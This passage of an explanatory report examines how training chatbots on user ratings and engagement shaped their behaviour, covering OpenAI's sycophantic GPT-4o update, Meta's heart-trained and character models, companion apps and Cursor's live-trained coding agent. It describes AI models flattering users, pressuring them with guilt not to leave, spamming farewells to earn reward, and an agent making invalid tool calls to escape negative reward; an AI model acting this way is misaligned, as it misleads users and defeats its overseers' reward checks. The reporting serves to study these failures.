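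Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds more favourably than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's words and, in many cases, regretted it. As in the booking example, people mark down harm they have noticed but may reward harm they have missed. The data cannot show whether the same people would have preferred a safer reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users.

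Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite harmful answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of harmful answers. A reward model that reflects more than users' immediate approval may therefore remove some of the incentive to give harmful answers created by raw ratings like those behind the GPT-4o update, though this one did not noticeably discourage them.

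## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users complained that it flattered them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts mostly agree on the sequence of events but do not establish how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

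### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a Times investigation, reported that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

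By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompt from before and after the change. The old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If he was right, a written instruction may have caused some of the flattery. OpenAI did not list the old prompt among the causes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with a later model, states that system prompts affect a model's output less than training does.

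### How thumbs ratings entered the reward

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. OpenAI then trains it with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

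The April update combined the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including to memory and how recent the training data was. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not disclosed what the primary signal was or how any of the signals were weighted.

Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher, as in the business-plan example. A third signal, for up-to-date facts, scores both replies the same.

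| Change | Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Weight on fresh facts | Lead of the candid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.10 |
| Thumbs only | 80% | 20% | 0% | +0.02 |
| Fresh facts only | 70% | 0% | 30% | +0.07 |
| Both | 50% | 20% | 30% | −0.01 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the reward still favoured candour. With both changes, the reward favours flattery, although the thumbs signal has the same weight as before. OpenAI similarly explained that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined.

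Memory, which lets ChatGPT use a person's earlier conversations, may have contributed too. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory can give a model more of a person's opinions to agree with, and in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models misled some users and not others based on notes about them.

It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's post, was surprised that thumbs data seemed to be influencing the model in this way for the first time, since the company had been collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models to follow the Model Spec, so it may have used them earlier in some form other than a direct reward.

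### How the candidate called HH won

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

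OpenAI confirms that users in the A/B test liked the model, but the detail about daily returns comes from those anonymous employees. That detail is plausible because Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that the company began in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI's posts describe thumbs ratings, but not return visits, as a reward signal in training. Return visits could still influence which candidate model OpenAI chose, so removing the thumbs signal from training would not have removed the pressure towards flattery. OpenAI also used the ratings twice, training the model to earn thumbs-up and then judging it partly by how many it earned.

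The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

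The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the three employees are right, staff had identified the problem by name before the release. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results, but OpenAI has not explained the difference.

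### Why the other checks missed it

OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as false statements and deception mainly to track progress, and these did not block launches.

None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users becoming emotionally reliant on models, but had not made this research part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

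Williams and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests can miss a model that exploits only a few users, so such a test would not have been a complete safeguard. But the April update flattered people so openly that the public noticed within a day or two, and even a crude test would probably have caught it.

The A/B test had a different limitation: it measured what people liked, and OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. The public complaints do not prove that the test was wrong about what users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and OpenAI has not published ratings from the days after the release. Most people may have liked HH, in which case the test worked as designed but was a poor guide to whether to release the model.

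### How much the ratings were to blame

OpenAI's posts show that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, had no sycophancy test in its release process, and released the update despite testers' doubts. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is more tentative. A week after the release, OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

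Press accounts attribute the problem more firmly to user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced it to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but do not name a source for this. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, an internal shift towards one-click user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, complicates this explanation. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which included GG, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain why GG was already sycophantic. Either other parts of the training also encouraged sycophancy, or user feedback had been influencing the model by another route.

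A direct test would be to retrain HH without the thumbs signal, change nothing else, and compare the two models' sycophancy. OpenAI has never published such a comparison or any estimate of how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. The case is good evidence that a company can make a chatbot sycophantic while optimizing for user approval, but much weaker evidence of how much harm one reward signal does.

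### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

OpenAI's explanation depends on users rewarding flattery, and independent experiments support this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models sided with the user. They used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had ruled against the writer every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

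They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their behaviour or did not. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the three experiments, people rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also rated their likelihood of returning about 13% higher in the two experiments for which the researchers give a percentage.

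Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Users who give flattery a thumbs-up may therefore sincerely believe the advice was good, and filtering out careless or dishonest ratings would not remove theirs. A friendlier tone made no measurable difference to how people judged the conflict, so making the chatbot less effusive would not remove its effect on their judgement.

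Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so some of the gap could reflect a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also included a neutral chatbot. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. Over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

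People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to report that it gave the most useful advice. A developer might therefore get a different result by asking which answer was most useful instead of which one people liked. Nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other chatbots, but a company that used a preference test to pick a single default would still give everybody the sycophantic one.

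### New rules and old targets

After the rollback, OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

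OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help when people later regret being flattered, as the owner of a failed business might. But in the simulations discussed earlier, recommenders that planned further ahead gained more from changing their users. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot's approval may report being satisfied with it for years, so long-term satisfaction is still a proxy for the user's well-being.

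The company kept its growth targets. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong defended tracking return visits, saying they showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". People do return to useful products, but OpenAI cannot tell usefulness from flattery by return visits alone.

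Altman's "code red" memo about user signals followed in December. In the newspaper account of the memo, an unnamed person who worked on the model says that relying on such signals had earlier produced a "wow" bump in daily use. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reports that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena. This public leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, so a company that trains to rank high on it is again optimizing for approval.

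ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It was close to one billion seven months later, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

### Sycophancy in later models

When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored how sycophantic the model's answers were in conversations resembling real use, and made that score part of the reward. In offline tests, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5's main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

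These are large improvements, and the A/B figures matter most because they come from real conversations. However, OpenAI does not say whether the same software graded the tests and supplied the reward. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid only the forms of flattery that the grader detects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned Goldman that training against sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". That would be an example of the nearest unblocked strategy, though nobody has shown that it happened with GPT-5.

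GPT-5 also introduced a feedback loop in the router, the component that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Because the router can only choose among a few models, it has far less room for extreme solutions than a model that writes its own text, but it could still learn to send people to whichever model pleases them most.

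Some users disliked GPT-5's tone, which they found colder, and in October Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again. About 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

In October 2025 OpenAI added tests of emotional reliance to its safety evaluations. These cover a related problem, in which the chatbot encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself. OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable answers rose from 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The company designs such offline tests to be close to a worst case, so the failure rates do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

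OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. In tests for emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers the two scores comparable and saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the new model on real users. But a model can praise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it, so these scores are only indirect evidence about whether the flattery has returned.

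## Meta's chat models trained on heart reactions and engagement

OpenAI has never published a comparison of GPT-4o with and without the thumbs reward, but Meta has published a similar one for its assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of one model that differed only in how much weight heart reactions had in training, and tested all three on the public. Another Meta team later described fifteen generations of character chatbots that it optimized for engagement, including one release that went wrong.

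### Predicting which replies earn a heart

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to react with a heart emoji, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were associated with continued use. Among new users, a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But ten points is a very large difference for such a rare reaction, and people who already like a product probably send more hearts and also come back more.

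Users never see the replies a model writes during training, so the team needed to estimate whether a reply would have received a heart. They trained a small Llama model on a million logged conversations, a tenth of them with hearts, to read up to ten turns and predict the reaction to the latest reply. Given one reply with a heart and one without, this classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users rarely send hearts to them. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the team kept them and relied on a separate safety reward.

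To check the classifier, Han and colleagues averaged its scores for each of ten earlier versions of the chat model on the same 10,000 prompts. They compared these averages with the change in hearts each version had produced in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, and they concluded that the classifier could screen new models before release. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation shows how well the classifier predicts hearts when no one is optimizing for its score.

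### What more weight on hearts did

Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The training software ran the three goals as separate tasks, each with its own reward model and prompts, so a reply to a heart prompt did not also have to score well on helpfulness. The heart prompts came from real conversations. For each prompt, the chat model wrote four replies and the software trained it towards the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift.

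| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live A/B test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test, and the gains amount to roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The larger gain is secure, but the smaller one is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and the calculation assumes that prompts are independent even though one user may send many.

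Han and colleagues reported that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16% at the two weights. These figures come from reward model scores, which have no natural zero, so the direction of the change means more than the percentages. Safety got worse by more than a point at both weights. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a change of tone could also matter most to the user.

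The model trained with the highest weight also began signing off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The classifier therefore learned to associate farewells with hearts, which led the chat model to produce more farewells. When a user typed gibberish, it answered with one goodbye after another. When another user greeted a heart-trained model partway through a conversation, the model replied that it had been nice chatting.

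Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only at the higher weight and considered the lower one a healthy balance. But the use of "bye" nearly tripled at the lower weight too, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, when a user said the day was going badly, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring reply ended by introducing a list of resources. A developer reading samples could easily miss this change, which is subtler than a string of goodbyes.

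Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, because a goodbye to someone who has just said hello would fail that test. They did not try this, and instead trained with several weights and chose one that did not go too far.

### Fifteen generations of character chatbots

The other Meta team worked on a product that lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that they tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the following spring, three to six weeks apart. One cycle works like this:

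1. Meta releases a model and logs its conversations with the public. Staff and paid testers chat with it on an internal site.
2. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, discards near-duplicates and balances the rest. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, for example, however popular it is.
3. Paid annotators read a conversation and choose the more engaging of two replies, or rewrite a bad one.
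4. Engineers train preference models on the annotators' choices. They also train smaller models on users' behaviour, to predict a thumbs-up, a heart or a further message within ten minutes.
5. Language models write several new replies to each logged prompt, and a reward model scores them. The best reply goes into the training data if its score passes a threshold. This step is called rejection sampling.
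6. Engineers train a new chat model from Llama 3.1 70B. It learns to imitate the chosen replies, gets small corrections for safety and style, and then goes through reinforcement learning on the preference model's scores.
7. The new model faces offline tests and then a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each version.

Most of the reward therefore comes from annotators' judgement of what is engaging, and users' behaviour has its main influence in the final A/B test. The recipe also starts from Llama 3.1 rather than the last release, which should stop drift from building up directly in the weights. Habits can still pass from one generation to the next through the logs, as Nie and colleagues showed with emoji. They hid all emoji from the reward model so that it could not favour them, yet the average number of emoji per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat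 model was copying the style of earlier replies in the logged conversations.

When the team trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's traffic instead of older traffic, users' depth of engagement was 10.6% higher. The preference models also became less accurate on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on its own batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%.

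### The engagement gains

Nie and colleagues track breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active. The table shows how much each release changed both, along with the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scores the new version's reply above the old version's.

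| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 (November) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
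| V14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 (March) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The team's main claim is that seven of eight releases improved engagement. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but breadth fell in V8 and depth fell in V12, so only six releases improved both. Five of the sixteen changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the rest had little to do with conversation. For example, V9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% when tested on its own, as much as the whole release did.

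Even so, the gains are large for a mature product. They would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth if each test compared a version with the one before it and every gain lasted. The tests ran for seven days, which is too short to show whether the gains lasted.

### Why V12 failed

V12 looked like the best model yet on public traffic, where the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. On internal traffic the figure was 43.7%. In the live test, engagement breadth stayed flat and engagement depth fell.

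Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, which made its scores unreliable. They also blame excessive emoji, although they found emoji in fewer of V12's replies (16.7%) than V10's (20.2%).

They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. They write that later versions kept to this limit, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1% and brought the largest gain in breadth of any release. V11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, the next largest. Neither rule is well tested, because there has been only one failure.

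After V12 the team also decided against using its models of user behaviour as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Those models had looked sound. In a small study, the ones that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation agreed closely with the preference model. Nie and colleagues give four reasons why they are nonetheless easy to exploit:

- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and wait for the final answer. The thumbs model therefore favoured long answers over questions.
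- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also resembles the goodbyes in the heart study.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals varies by topic, for instance between romantic role-play and image requests. A model can predict the signal by recognising the topic, without judging the reply at all. A chatbot trained on its scores might then gain by steering people towards certain topics, though the team does not report seeing this.
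- The models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

Nie and colleagues never say outright that V12's reward included these models. They cite V12's failure as a reason for dropping the models, which suggests that the reward did include them, but the failure may only show that a model can overfit any learned reward.

The researchers kept the thumbs-up and continuation models as extra scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. Rejection sampling can only select from replies that existing models have written, and the new model then learns to imitate the selected ones. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection over many steps, using replies from the model as it changes, so it can move the model much further towards whatever the score favours.

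### Chai's earlier experiment

Chai Research, a smaller company with an app for chatting with fictional characters and AI friends, had tried a similar idea two years earlier without changing the chatbot's weights. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on users' behaviour. For every message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. The team compared three versions of the reward model with a chatbot that had none, over thirty days:

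| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most retained the fewest users. According to the paper's summary, a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" more than 30% better retention, but the 30% came from a test in which length rose by only 16.8%. Both measures are called engagement, but a company that trains on one can do noticeably worse on the other.

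The choice of signal also determines which bad habit a model is likely to learn. Meta's assistant learned to end conversations early when it was trained on heart reactions. Rewarding continued conversation gives a chatbot an incentive to keep people from leaving.

### Whether engagement is a fair goal

Irvine and colleagues defend using engagement by arguing that people use social chatbots for entertainment, so captivating replies will make them talk for longer and come back. Behavioural data is also cheaper to collect than human ratings, and less subjective. Nie and colleagues add that optimizing for engagement need not make other qualities worse. As their character models improved from V2 to V8, violations of the instructions users had written for their characters fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

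*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom saw the effect as positive. One participant took her medication more reliably because her companion nudged her. Another stopped both his medication and his therapy after his companion suggested other ways to manage stress, and he also counted this as help. Users' own reports therefore can't settle whether they benefit.

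Critics dispute the assumption that people keep chatting because they enjoy it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps, including Chai, by having GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after a short chat. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance through guilt or by hinting that it had more to tell them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the effect, not enjoyment. People also thought worse of the app and were more inclined to leave it for good. The audit can't show whether the companions learned the tactic from engagement data or developers wrote it into their instructions, but a reward for continued conversation would favour it either way.

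*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that ran for four weeks, compared with seven days for Meta's tests. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less eager to form a relationship, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet attachment to the relationship-seeking versions grew, as measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended. The conversations had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

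If companion apps work the same way, a week-long test would overstate how much people will like a warmer chatbot and miss most of the attachment. But Kirk and colleagues assigned people to short daily chats, and people who seek out a companion may react differently.

The evidence on well-being is less settled. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that AI companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, though this does not prove that the use was the cause.

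Engagement seems a reasonable measure of whether a fictional character is entertaining, but a poor measure of whether a companion is good for someone. The tests that Nie and colleagues list cover safety, refusals, tone, formatting and instruction following. None of them measured whether users were better off, so a release that made lonely people more dependent could have counted as a success.

### What regulators have done

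Public pressure on Meta grew in August 2025, when Reuters published two investigations, which *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) describes. One revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The other reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man, was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. Neither report shows that training on engagement caused the chatbots' behaviour.

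American states acted first. In September 2026 California passed a law that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

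New York went further that month, with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour towards under-18s, including flattery and claims to have emotions or a real relationship with the child. It also covers any user whose age the company has not checked, and fines can reach $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, to guilt them into talking longer, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). This closely matches what De Freitas and colleagues found.

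Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell banned behaviour from ordinary responsiveness. In the think-tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned of a patchwork of rules. She prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards to blanket bans.

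The main provisions of both state laws cover how a chatbot behaves, how long minors can use it and what its operator must check, but they do not restrict which reward signals companies use. A developer could still train a companion to maximize return visits and filter flattery out of what minors see. Training could then favour a subtler tactic that passes the filter, as it did in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

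## Cursor's coding models retrained every few hours on users' reactions

Meta released new versions of its character chatbots three to six weeks apart, while Cursor releases new versions of its coding models every few hours. Cursor also has better signals to train on than hearts or return visits, because programmers who get bad code often notice and undo it. Its engineers have described two cases in which a model still learned to avoid negative reward by doing less work.

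### Teaching Cursor Tab when to stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next action in the editor and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (reinforcement learning) that the model runs whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

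Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could guess what the programmer intends. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter, according to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back poor suggestions.

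Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so Tab should not. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Tab never receives the value of p. Training makes suggestions more common in situations where they have earned reward and less common where they have lost it.

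Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on Tab's ability to jump to another part of the code and suggest more. The simple version would give the same reward for a closing bracket as for ten correct lines, so a model trained on it could increase its reward by suggesting only obvious code.

Cursor's training method is in the same family as YouTube's REINFORCE and also needs on-policy data. Google corrected for its stale logs with importance weights, whereas Cursor releases each new version to its users and collects fresh data from it. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, which corresponds to at least 25 million requests if traffic is even through the day.

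The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30, and reject about 49, down from 70.

Withholding 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected, would by itself have raised the accept rate by 27%. Almost all of the improvement could therefore have come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, without making better ones. That is still useful to programmers, and it was Cursor's goal.

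### Live training for the Composer agent

A bad suggestion from Tab briefly distracts the user. Composer can do more damage because it is an agent, a model that carries out a request by reading files, editing code and running commands. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended live training to Composer.

In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Users then get the new version through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

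Cursor has not published the full reward. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for the later Composer 2, described the signals only as signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. Cursor has disclosed more about how it judges its agent in A/B tests. It tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's replies for signs of satisfaction.

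In the same interview, Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies much of the training infrastructure, explained why Cursor doesn't rely on live training alone. In a simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times. If most attempts succeed, a failed one was below the model's usual standard. A real user makes each request once, so a failure may mean only that the task was hard. Cursor therefore needs very large batches of live data to average out the noise.

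A failed attempt also does more harm when a customer is waiting for the result. Dzhulgakov pointed out that live training amounts to running A/B tests on users, so even trial versions have to be good. Cassano called this a paradox, because users must already like a model before it can learn from them. Composer first learns to reason and use tools in simulations, and live training then refines it.

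Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but the first two changes both suggest improvement and come from different kinds of evidence. These modest gains would matter if Cursor could repeat them over many cycles.

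### Two ways to avoid a negative reward

A tool call is an agent's request to read a file or run a command. To keep the training data clean, Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. This led to the first reward hack, in which Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

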